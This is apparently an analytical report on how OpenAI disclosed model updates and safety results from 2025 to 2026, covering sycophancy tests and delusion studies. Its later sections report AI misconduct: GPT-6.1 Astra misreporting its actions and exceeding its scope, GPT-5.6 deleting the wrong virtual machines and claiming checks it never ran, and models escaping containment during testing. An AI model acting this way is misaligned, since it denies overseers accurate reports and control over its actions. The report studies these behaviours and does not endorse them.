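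OpenAI has since disclosed a change of this kind on time. Its release note of 26 October 2026, *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API*, included a one-sentence warning that some Plus and Pro users might see GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol. The warning didn't identify which users would be affected, but anyone who found a different model and effort level in the menu could learn why.

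### The complaints about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, some users complained that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, had got worse. After the events of January and July, such complaints shouldn't be dismissed, but the circumstances of Astra's release make them poor evidence that the model had changed.

The first problem is that individual subscribers who said in September that Astra had declined were comparing it with a few weeks' use at most, and those who had started on different days had different baselines. Astra went first to enterprise customers with access to Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity platform, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Pro subscribers, who were used to getting new models on launch day, had to wait, and Altman apologised.

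Expectations were also unusually high. OpenAI had presented Astra as a generational leap and the beginning of the "AGI era" (artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work). The Free Press Journal reported that Astra scored 100 per cent on one hacking benchmark, against 5.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that OpenAI reserved those abilities for a small group of trusted security defenders. From the first day, an ordinary subscriber who tried similar work would have found the model much weaker than reported.

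Chance alone produces many apparent declines. Suppose Astra never changes and completes a certain kind of task 80 per cent of the time. If a user tries five of these tasks in one week and five in the next, the chance of at least two fewer successes in the second week is 11 per cent. Among 100,000 users, about 11,000 would see a decline this large. About as many would see an equally large improvement, but they would have much less reason to post about it.

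To show a real change, a tester would need saved answers to compare with new ones, as in the tests of earlier models, and both sets would have to come from the same thinking level. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent, by the usual statistical standard, a tester who used fresh questions each time would need about 300 on each date, far more than most people who complain about a chatbot have.

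Thinking time can be measured more directly, by counting the tokens the model spends on reasoning. Timing the answers isn't enough, because they may arrive sooner if the model is thinking less or if OpenAI has made its servers more efficient. OpenAI made both changes within days of each other in July 2026. Faster servers don't reduce the number of reasoning tokens. Developers can count these tokens through the API, but they set the level of effort there themselves, so a steady count wouldn't prove that OpenAI hadn't changed ChatGPT's defaults.

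OpenAI could settle the matter much faster by publishing its records. A dated list of the thinking level behind each setting would have shown Extended users in January that their level had dropped, and could have shown Astra's critics in September whether anything had changed.

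## Updates published with safety results, November 2025 to November 2026

OpenAI documented some of its other changes much better. When it launched GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, it published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that covered mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI had promised 16 days earlier that it would add both to its standard safety tests. Users had waited 24 days for similar results on the October version of GPT-5 Instant.

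But GPT-5.1 had a new name, and OpenAI had long published safety reports for big launches. It often still published only a few sentences when it updated a model without changing the name.

### Four short notes

Between January and May 2026, OpenAI announced four such updates to its Instant models. In January, it said GPT-5.2 Instant would be "more conversational" and better at adapting its tone. In February, it said the same model would more reliably put the most important information first when giving advice. In March, it promised fewer teasing phrases from GPT-5.3 Instant. In May, it said GPT-5.5 Instant would give fewer very long answers and use fewer bullet points. It also warned that the GPT-5.5 models would lose canvas, a separate window for editing text and code.

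All four notes give the date of the update, and only January's is too vague for users to check. None mentions safety tests. This omission matters because the May update coincided with much larger changes than a shift in the style of the answers.

The evidence is in the GPT-5.6 system card that OpenAI published on 6 August. It lists separate scores for GPT-5.5 Instant, its May update and its June update, so the first column is presumably the version OpenAI launched. Each score is the percentage of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules.

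| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Sexual content | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 91.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9 | 99.1 | 93.9 | 92.2 |
| Self-harm, standard test | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 83.9 | 85.2 | 96.7 | 90.1 |
| Emotional reliance, long simulated conversations | 96.5 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
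| Eating disorders, users under 18 | 63.7 | 65.7 | 63.5 | 80.8 |

With the May update, the failure rate on prompts about sexual content involving minors fell from 17.1 to 0.9 per cent, and the failure rate on gore roughly halved. GPT-5.5 Instant had scored worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on both tests, so OpenAI was probably repairing faults in the original release. The May note mentioned bullet points but not these safety changes.

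With the June update, failures in long conversations about self-harm fell from 14.8 to 3.3 per cent, while failures on sexual content involving minors rose again, to 6.1 per cent.

Like the October 2025 scores, these percentages don't reflect ordinary use, because OpenAI again chose difficult cases and ran the tests without the extra filters that protect ChatGPT users. But it gave all the versions the same tests, so their scores can be compared. The differences show that an update can change safety substantially even when its note describes a change in style, so readers can't assume that safety is unchanged when a note doesn't mention it.

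The card probably covers the March update to GPT-5.3 Instant too, because OpenAI says the figures for older models come from their latest versions. But it has no score for the version before that update, so nobody can use it to check whether OpenAI changed anything besides the teasing phrases. GPT-5.2 Instant doesn't appear in the card's safety tables.

OpenAI did publish results for the May and June updates, but as a comparison for the next model. By 6 August, the May version had been available for up to 70 days and the June version for up to 43. OpenAI was replacing GPT-5.5 Instant that week.

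### The GPT-5.6 update of August 2026

OpenAI documented the August update much better from the start, publishing an announcement with examples of the new style and a system card on the same day. One example shows what OpenAI meant by "more focused answers". A user asks whether they can cycle to Ocean Beach in San Francisco after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant's answer is a list covering rain, wind and temperature, followed by a paragraph of caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer is yes, with a brief warning about a headwind.

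Codex and Work kept the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so there were now two safety reports under that name, the one OpenAI had published in July and the August card. The August scores did not describe the model in Codex and Work.

#### The claim about factual errors

In the announcement, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Luna gave answers with at least one factual error 62 per cent less often than GPT-5.5 Instant, and that Sol did so 68 per cent less often. Both figures came from OpenAI's own test of financial, medical and legal prompts. The Decoder noted that nobody had independently verified them.

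The card also reports smaller improvements for Luna than the one in the announcement. OpenAI tested factual accuracy on three sets of prompts: the high-stakes financial, medical and legal ones; ordinary conversations that rely heavily on facts; and conversations in which users had reported a mistake by an earlier model. A language model with web access looked for errors. Sol reduced error rates by roughly 60 per cent on all three sets. Luna, the new model for free users, reduced them by more than 60 per cent on the high-stakes set, which was the result OpenAI gave in the announcement, but by only about 30 per cent on the other two.

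The underlying error rates appear only in a chart. It's also unclear which version of GPT-5.5 Instant OpenAI used for the comparison. The card's main safety tables list the May and June updates separately from plain "GPT-5.5 Instant", but its text on factual errors uses only the plain name. If the name means the same thing throughout, OpenAI measured the improvement against a version it had already replaced twice.

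#### Safety results that got worse

Sol did significantly worse than the June update on gore and sexual content. OpenAI said an additional filter in ChatGPT was meant to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users.

The more worrying decline was in long conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI tests with a simulated user who tries to draw out harmful answers over many messages. Sol broke OpenAI's rules in 9.9 per cent of its replies, three times the rate of the June update, and OpenAI called the decline statistically significant. It also said that it had seen no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance when it tried the model online, and that after launch it would investigate why the results differed.

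Both findings could be correct, since a simulated user can be much more persistent than most real ones. But a trial on real users might also miss a serious decline because relevant messages are so rare. If OpenAI collected a million messages for each version, about 500 in each group would contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, by its own 2025 estimate. If the old model answered 1 per cent of these badly and the new one 2 per cent, OpenAI could expect 5 bad answers from the old model and 10 from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI didn't publish the size of its trial, so outsiders can't tell how reassuring the result is.

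Some smaller declines probably mean little. Sol scored 90.6 per cent on extremism, down from 94.3 for the June update, but OpenAI did not consider the difference significant. All the extremism scores in the table are consistent with a test of only 53 prompts. If the test was that small, the decline amounts to two answers.

The card also includes OpenAI's first dedicated tests for users under 18. Sol did much better than GPT-5.5 Instant on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, though it failed nearly one in five of the difficult prompts about eating disorders. Confusingly, OpenAI reports gains and then says there were no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions.

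The card has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI said in the announcement that Sol "offers a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn’t be useful". This is close to a claim that the model had become less sycophantic, but OpenAI published no score to support it.

#### Health scores and the length of answers

Sol's results on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, were better. Longer answers tend to score higher on this test because they have more chances to include something the graders want. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length:

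adjusted score = original score − 2.99 × (average length − 2,000) ÷ 500

Length is in characters. An average answer of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains them.

GPT-5.5 Instant scored 50.9 with answers averaging 1,922 characters, or 51.4 after adjusting for length. Sol scored 52.1 with answers averaging 1,514 characters, or 55.0 after the adjustment. Only 1.2 points of the 3.6-point improvement came from the unadjusted scores, and the rest came from shorter answers. The adjustment is a fair way to reward brevity, but readers who see only the adjusted scores could think the answers had become much more complete. On HealthBench Professional, the separate test for clinicians, the adjustment made almost no difference and Sol improved by 15.6 points.

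In its announcement, OpenAI did not mention the declines on self-harm, gore and sexual content. It linked to the card for safety details and summarised only the new protections for teenagers.

### The GPT-6 Luna update of October 2026

The clearest example of a trade-off is OpenAI's 29 October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna, the model for Free and Go users and for people who aren't logged in. OpenAI updated it to give shorter answers with less flattering language. Plus and Pro users would get it only after using up their GPT-6 message allowance. Infobae reported that OpenAI published an addendum to the model's system card the same day, and that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures.

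| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard (more difficult questions) | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Factual error rates, six measures | Lower on all six | Higher on all six |

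The answers became about 12 per cent shorter, and every health score fell. The largest relative decline was about a sixth, on HealthBench Hard.

Shorter answers don't seem to fully explain the decline in the health results. A brief reply is more likely to leave out something useful, but OpenAI had already adjusted the main HealthBench score for length. If the lengths in the table come from that test, and OpenAI used the same formula as in August, the unadjusted score fell by about 4.5 points, from 58.5 to 54.0, and the adjustment made up for roughly half of that decline.

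The new version scored 3.05 points lower than the old one on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of mental health situations. Infobae gives a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of about 0.97 for the new score. If the old score was equally uncertain and the two varied independently, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. The decline is probably real, though the evidence isn't overwhelming.

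#### Why the rise in factual errors matters

The six measures are probably the same ones OpenAI used in August, when it calculated two error rates for each of three sets of prompts. The two rates were the percentage of claims that were wrong and the percentage of answers containing at least one error.

Shorter answers should contain errors less often, because they make fewer claims. If an average answer makes 25 claims, each with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, about 40 per cent of answers will contain an error. With 22 claims and the same chance of error per claim, about 36 per cent will. If Luna's answers made fewer claims and still contained errors more often, its individual claims must have become noticeably less reliable.

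OpenAI showed the error rates in the addendum only in a chart, so readers could see that reliability had fallen and estimate by how much, but they couldn't get exact figures. OpenAI needed those figures to draw the chart and could have printed them in a table, as it did for health. It had also shown its August error rates only in a chart, even though it gave precise percentages for that improvement in the announcement.

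Infobae cites only the addendum for the losses, which suggests that the ordinary release note left them out and that users had to open a technical report to learn about them. The note did describe the intended reduction in flattery. However, Infobae cites the AI news site Mixed, which pointed out that the note had no sample conversations or comparative results, so readers couldn't tell how much flattery had decreased.

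#### Was the update still worthwhile?

OpenAI has a reasonable case for the update. The new version's factual error rates were still lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model free users had in August, and many people prefer shorter answers without compliments. Flattery can also cause harm that factual accuracy tests don't measure.

The comparison with August is less favourable on health. GPT-5.6 Luna had scored 53.3 on HealthBench, against 50.4 for the first GPT-6 version in Chat and 48.2 for the second. These scores come from different reports, and OpenAI may have changed its methods in between, so the exact differences may not mean much. The score on the clinicians' test, however, was higher in October than in August. Still, someone who uses the free version to ask about symptoms would have good reason to want a warning.

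One sentence in the release note would have been enough, such as "This version makes somewhat more factual errors than the previous one, including on health questions." Users could then have checked important answers more carefully or used the Think button, which OpenAI had added in August to give free users more reasoning on hard questions.

### GPT-6.2 Sol in the Chat tab

On 23 November 2026, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for ordinary chats to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users. Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Sol for Work, Codex and the API six days earlier, and that the models in Work and Codex would not change. As in August, people could use two different models with the same name in different parts of ChatGPT.

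The duplication also makes independent test results harder to use. unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026) noted that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Sol 57 points on its general index, compared with a median of 44 for similar models. But the company had tested the API version at maximum effort, so the score is weak evidence of how the model in the Chat tab performs.

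OpenAI did publish some results of its own for the chat version. The chat version scored 71.7 per cent on understanding images, compared with 47.4 per cent for GPT-6, and followed instructions in especially difficult requests 78.1 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent. It followed OpenAI's safety policies in 91 to 94 per cent of challenging conversations, while GPT-6 did so in 77 to 80 per cent.

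Press reports differ on which users the last figures cover. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026) presents them as results for users under 18, while unwire.hk describes them simply as results for challenging conversations. Figures for teenagers alone would not show whether the model became safer for adults. Neither article breaks the figures down by subject, so readers can't tell whether the model improved equally on self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content.

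OpenAI kept GPT-6 in the model menu, so paying users who disliked the new version could go back, and could compare the two on their own questions. This was impossible when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Notices on different pages

Someone who regularly checked OpenAI's Model Release Notes would have missed many of these changes. On 22 August 2026, the page had no entry for the August update to GPT-5.6. It already had an entry for 18 August about the Model Spec, so the omission wasn't simply a delay in updating the page. The page also had no entry for the June update to GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI had announced in the separate ChatGPT release notes. It lacked entries for the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 Instant, though it recorded later updates to the last two.

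Safety results can be equally hard to find. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Luna in Work and Codex on 22 September and put its safety results in an appendix to the report on GPT-6 Astra. In October it published a separate report for the Chat versions of Sol and Luna, followed by the addendum of 29 October. OpenAI's Deployment safety site lists both October documents by name, but someone looking for the September results would have to know to open the Astra report.

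On 19 June 2026, Çıtak (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant now performed about as well as its Thinking models on health questions. OpenAI released another version of GPT-5.5 Instant five days later. Readers could not tell from the model's name alone whether the claim applied to the earlier version, the later one, or both.

Infobae cites OpenAI's release notes on who received the Luna update of 29 October. The ChatGPT release notes had no entry for it two days after the update, so OpenAI must have published the note on another page or added it later. On 10 November, OpenAI announced in its combined feed for ChatGPT and the API that developers could have GPT-6 Luna process their requests in India, Japan or Australia. A single feed would help if OpenAI recorded every model change there and linked each one to its test results.

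### Known updates, May 2025 to November 2026

The table covers text models in ChatGPT. It includes some models that were new to the Chat tab, such as GPT-6.2 Sol, because OpenAI was already using the same name for a different version elsewhere. GPT-5.1 isn't in the table because its name was new. "Not in notice" means the announcement had no results for the new version.

| Update | Announced by release? | Change explained? | Test results and delay | Limitations stated? |
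|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025: GPT-4o system prompt | Yes | Yes | Not in notice | No |
| Early June 2025: o4-mini | No, only at withdrawal | Partly | Not in notice | No |
| Mid-August 2025: warmer GPT-5 | Yes | Yes | About 10 weeks | Only in general terms |
| Late September 2025: safety routing | Only as a plan | Partly | None for the router | No |
| 3 October 2025: GPT-5 Instant | Yes | Yes | 24 days | Not until the addendum |
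| 10 January 2026: GPT-5.2 Thinking | No, 25 days late | Partly | Not in notice | No |
| 22 January 2026: GPT-5.2 Instant | Yes | Partly | Not in notice | No |
| 3 February 2026: GPT-5.2 Thinking | No, one day late | Partly | Not in notice | No |
| 10 February 2026: GPT-5.2 Instant | Yes | Yes | Not in notice | No |
| 16 March 2026: GPT-5.3 Instant | Yes | Yes | Probably within 143 days | No |
| 28 May 2026: GPT-5.5 Instant | Yes | Style only | Within 70 days | Loss of canvas |
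| 24 June 2026: GPT-5.5 Instant | Yes | Not in API changelog | Within 43 days | Not in API changelog |
| July 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol effort experiment | No | No | Not in notice | No |
| 6 August 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in Chat | Yes | Yes | Same day | In system card |
| 7 October 2026: GPT-6 Sol and Luna in Chat | Yes | Yes | With the launch | Yes |
| 16 October 2026: GPT-6 Pro | Yes | Yes | Not in notice | No |
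| 29 October 2026: GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Yes | Same day | In addendum |
| 23 November 2026: GPT-6.2 Sol in Chat | Yes | Yes | Same day, selected figures | None reported |

The limitation OpenAI stated on 7 October concerned Intelligent UI, a feature that lets GPT-6 answer with charts, buttons and other interactive elements. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*, the company admitted there was "still work ahead" on the model's judgement about design. This limitation is much easier to admit than a higher rate of factual errors.

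OpenAI announced most of the updates in the table on time, and the exceptions were mainly changes to thinking time. It was much slower to publish test results. Four updates had results at launch, all in August 2026 or later, and each brought a new or substantially revised model to the Chat tab.

Size alone doesn't explain the difference, however. The Luna update of 29 October kept the same name and mainly changed the style of the answers, much like the GPT-5.5 Instant update of 28 May. OpenAI published a safety addendum for Luna on the day of release, while the earliest scores in the table for the May update came ten weeks after its release. On 16 October, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Pro would respond faster, use tools better and set several agents to work on one task, but its note included no safety results. An update that lets a model do more on its own could affect safety at least as much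 as one that shortens its answers.

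## Whether bad behaviour now blocks a launch

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to test its models for sycophancy and to hold back models that behaved badly. A company can keep the first promise without keeping the second if it finds a fault and launches the model anyway. OpenAI has published good evidence that it tested GPT-5 for sycophancy, but much less for later models. It has shelved one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its behaviour, and released several others that it knew had got worse in some respect.

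### The sycophancy test for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months after the rollback, has a section on sycophancy that describes an offline test. The company gave each model a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT conversations and could prompt a bad answer, then scored the answers, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy.

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
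| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.040 |

The fast model's score was 64 per cent lower than GPT-4o's. OpenAI also checked a random sample of real answers from early A/B tests. Compared with GPT-4o, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common in answers to free users and 75 per cent less common in answers to paying users.

The online figures are the best evidence OpenAI has published that ordinary ChatGPT answers became less sycophantic, because they come from people using the product normally. OpenAI called them preliminary and left out the underlying rates. It also didn't explain the offline test's scale, so a score of 0.052 could mean that about one answer in twenty was sycophantic or that most answers were very slightly sycophantic. The baseline was the latest GPT-4o, so neither comparison includes the version OpenAI withdrew in April.

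OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. This was a sensible response to the April failure, but it makes the test results harder to trust, because training against a grader mainly removes the faults the grader can detect.

Suppose 25 of every 100 answers are sycophantic. The grader detects 15 of them, mostly gushing praise, and misses 10 in which the model accepts a user's one-sided account of a quarrel. If training removes 10 of the 15 it detects and none of the 10 it misses, the measured rate falls by two thirds but the true rate by only 40 per cent. Measuring real conversations wouldn't reveal the difference if OpenAI used the same grader for them, and the company didn't say whether it had.

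### What later safety reports measured

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that it was also researching emotional dependency and mental distress, which were hard to measure partly because they were rare. In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for both to its safety reports and later extended them to long simulated conversations. But neither the October addendum nor the safety chapters of the July and August 2026 reports on GPT-5.6 include a sycophancy score.

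OpenAI may still be testing every model for sycophancy without publishing the scores, as it did with the warmer GPT-5 of August 2025. Its promise allows that, but readers can't compare GPT-5's score with those of the models that replaced it.

The newer tests are not a substitute, because a model could praise every bad business plan and still pass. People who ask for an opinion of such a plan needn't be deluded or dependent on ChatGPT. One test in the July 2026 report comes closer. OpenAI examined cases in which a patient suggests a diagnosis, and checked whether the model's written reasoning reveals that the suggestion influenced its conclusion. The influence showed up in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning more often than in GPT-5.5's. That makes deference easier to detect, but it doesn't show how often the model defers to a patient who is wrong.

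The same report describes a method that would suit detecting sycophancy well. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then checks the replacements for faults. This lets OpenAI estimate, before release, how common a rare fault will be. For example, it forecast that disallowed answers about mental health would fall from about 0.03 to 0.02 per cent, while disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent.

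To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real answers. The estimates for disallowed content were typically off by a factor of 1.2. A bigger weakness is that the new model writes only the last answer. If it would gradually lead someone into a delusion during a fifty-message conversation, the simulation could miss the problem, because an older model wrote the earlier answers. Ordinary flattery is easier to catch in a single answer. OpenAI could have replayed old conversations with the April 2025 candidate and counted the compliments. Its written findings for GPT-5.6 don't mention sycophancy.

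OpenAI set no pass mark in the sycophancy section of the GPT-5 card. In July 2026 it wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol still met its "safety bar" despite the forecast rise in sexual content, but did not say what that bar was. It is more specific about severe risks such as biological weapons, where it compares test results with thresholds to help decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. The August version of Sol exceeded three of the four thresholds that apply to helping novices.

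### Independent tests of later models

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, before GPT-5 came out, so the exercise can't show whether GPT-5 or its successors improved.

Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London later compared GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and one model each from Anthropic, Google and xAI. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, they invented a depressed, withdrawn user called Lee who believes the world is a computer simulation. They based him on published cases and consulted psychiatrists who had treated similar patients. They tested each model at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116 turns. For each scenario, they defined what counted as a failure, such as returning Lee's romantic feelings.

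GPT-4o at first denied that it had emotions or consciousness, but by the end of the conversation it called itself "an emergent mind". When Lee considered stopping his medication, it agreed that the drugs dulled his perception of the simulation and suggested he log what he noticed without them. GPT-5.2 became more reliable as the conversation went on. When asked for a letter telling Lee's family about the simulation, it declined to present the idea as true and offered to help him tell them that he was frightened and needed support. The researchers concluded that GPT-5.2 had "effectively reversed" GPT-4o's safety profile in their data.

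The study shows that a newer OpenAI model could withstand a long conversation that GPT-4o couldn't. It doesn't show how often either model fails in ordinary use, because most users are unlike Lee. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also criticises the study for covering only five models and for letting testers adapt the script, which makes the comparison less controlled. The result applies only to the version of GPT-5.2 the researchers used, and OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant twice in early 2026.

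Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran a much larger test, simulating more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measuring 14 behaviours, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. Digital Trends, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that had improved on both delusions and unhealthy dependence, but gave no figures.

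Most of the models would still help with a farewell note or a story about suicide when the user's distress should have been obvious. Often the same answer both urged the user to seek support and supplied the harmful material. A grader that gives credit for mentioning a helpline could pass such an answer, so the scoring rules matter as much as the number of conversations. Tests with realistic simulated users also don't measure how common a failure is in practice, unless they include each kind of user in the right proportion.

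*DelusionEval* (2026) had various models write the next reply in 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions. When the histories included 350 more of the earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. GPT-5.2's growing caution with Lee may therefore not extend to other models or other users. Newer models weren't consistently better than older ones from the same company.

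The researchers also reran GPT-4o on these histories. It behaved much better than in the original transcripts, even though GPT-4o had written most of those too. This is partly because the researchers had selected conversations that were harmful. But the original users may also have had a different model snapshot, a different system prompt or stored memories, so replaying conversations may make ChatGPT look safer than it was.

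*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that models behaved very differently in the chat app than through the API, which most automated tests use. In the app, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, though even updated models still behaved badly at substantial rates. When the researchers tested one API label twice, two months apart, its behaviour had completely reversed, which suggests that independent safety results can go out of date as quickly as OpenAI's own.

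The good average sycophancy scores in the GPT-5 card don't rule out dangerous individual answers. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes a role-play test of GPT-5 in which a character talked about "purifying" himself and his wife with fire. GPT-5 didn't challenge the idea at first and suggested calling the emergency services only after the character went further. A single role-play doesn't show how common such answers are.

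Fewer researchers have tested recent models for everyday flattery. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models on conflicts at work and in private life. GPT-5.4 ranked around the middle, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most. Many models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work. The ranking doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

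This kind of sycophancy is hard to test because there's often no agreed right answer. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a comparison of the app and the API, avoids part of the problem by using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers give a model the same conflict twice, once from each side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever asks, and the researchers can count such cases without using another model as a judge.

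### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

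Jain told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The Wall Street Journal didn't identify the evaluations. In some tests the model gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

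Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was finished, which was an improvement OpenAI wanted. The two results may be connected, since a model that has learned to persist through obstacles may also exceed limits its user has set. Jain said the right balance was hard to find. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep working on the underlying model.

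It's unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but that doesn't show the safety team could have stopped the release if other executives had wanted to go ahead. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a separate report in The New York Times that the model had missed OpenAI's safety standards. None of these accounts gives the model's scores, the standard it had to meet or how far it fell short.

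#### The 2025 promise or the summer's incidents?

The decision fits what OpenAI promised in May 2025, when it named deception as one of four behaviours that could block a launch. The company cancelled a more capable product at an awkward time, the day before its annual developer conference.

But OpenAI had more urgent reasons to be careful. Since July, its models had escaped containment during testing and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another had accessed an Australian health database. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models on tasks involving outside tools. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* mentions agents that had accessed government websites. Regardless of what the company had promised a year earlier, releasing a model that was worse at respecting limits would have been hard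 to defend that month.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.6 two months earlier supports this explanation. In its July system card, the company reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. In one case, a user at OpenAI authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. In another, Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and checked an equation when it hadn't.

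GPT-5.6 exceeded its authority and misreported its work, the same two faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 anyway, saying the absolute rates were low and advising users to supervise it on long tasks. Perhaps GPT-6.1 Astra's rates were much higher, or the summer's incidents had made OpenAI less willing to accept such behaviour. OpenAI would need to publish comparable rates for both models to settle the question.

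The promise and the incidents may both have played a part, but this case is weak evidence that the promise works because the incidents alone might have led OpenAI to shelve the model. Suppose a reader starts out 50 per cent confident that the promise affects OpenAI's decisions. If OpenAI had a 90 per cent chance of shelving the model because of the promise and the incidents together, and a 70 per cent chance because of the incidents alone, the news should raise the reader's confidence to only 56 per cent.

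A cancelled chat update would be much stronger evidence. Suppose OpenAI dropped an update that users had liked in A/B tests, because testers found it too flattering. If the chance of this were 50 per cent with the promise and 5 per cent without it, the reader's confidence should rise from 50 to 91 per cent. OpenAI has not publicly described such a case. The o4-mini rollback of June 2025 doesn't qualify, because the snapshot had already reached users.

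An earlier delay is even less relevant to the promise. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called it possibly the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. The promise concerned a model's manner and honesty, whereas OpenAI had already treated dangerous capabilities as a possible reason to stop a launch since before April 2025.

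### Models released with known declines

OpenAI has launched at least four models or updates after its own tests showed that something had got worse.

| Release | What had got worse | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, compared with GPT-4o | Launched and promised improvements |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Actions beyond what users intended | Launched and advised supervision |
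| GPT-5.6 Sol in Chat, August 2026 | Long conversations about self-harm | Launched and promised to investigate |
| GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 | Health scores and factual accuracy | Launched and reported the results |

The GPT-5 case came three months after the promise. OpenAI called both declines statistically significant, though its researchers judged the sexual content to be of low severity. It also found that the fast model had become worse at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, and promised a fix.

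Not all of these launches break the promise, because it didn't require OpenAI to stop every model that did worse on any test. GPT-5 was also clearly less deceptive than o3. When OpenAI gave the models coding tasks they couldn't complete, GPT-5 Thinking misrepresented what it had done 17 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for o3. If OpenAI had blocked GPT-5 over hate speech, users would have kept GPT-4o, which was nearly three times as sycophantic by the company's own measure.

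The August 2026 launch is harder to defend, because OpenAI put off investigating its conflicting self-harm results until after the release. Mowshowitz had wanted the company to explain such warnings before a launch.

### When a test can stop a release

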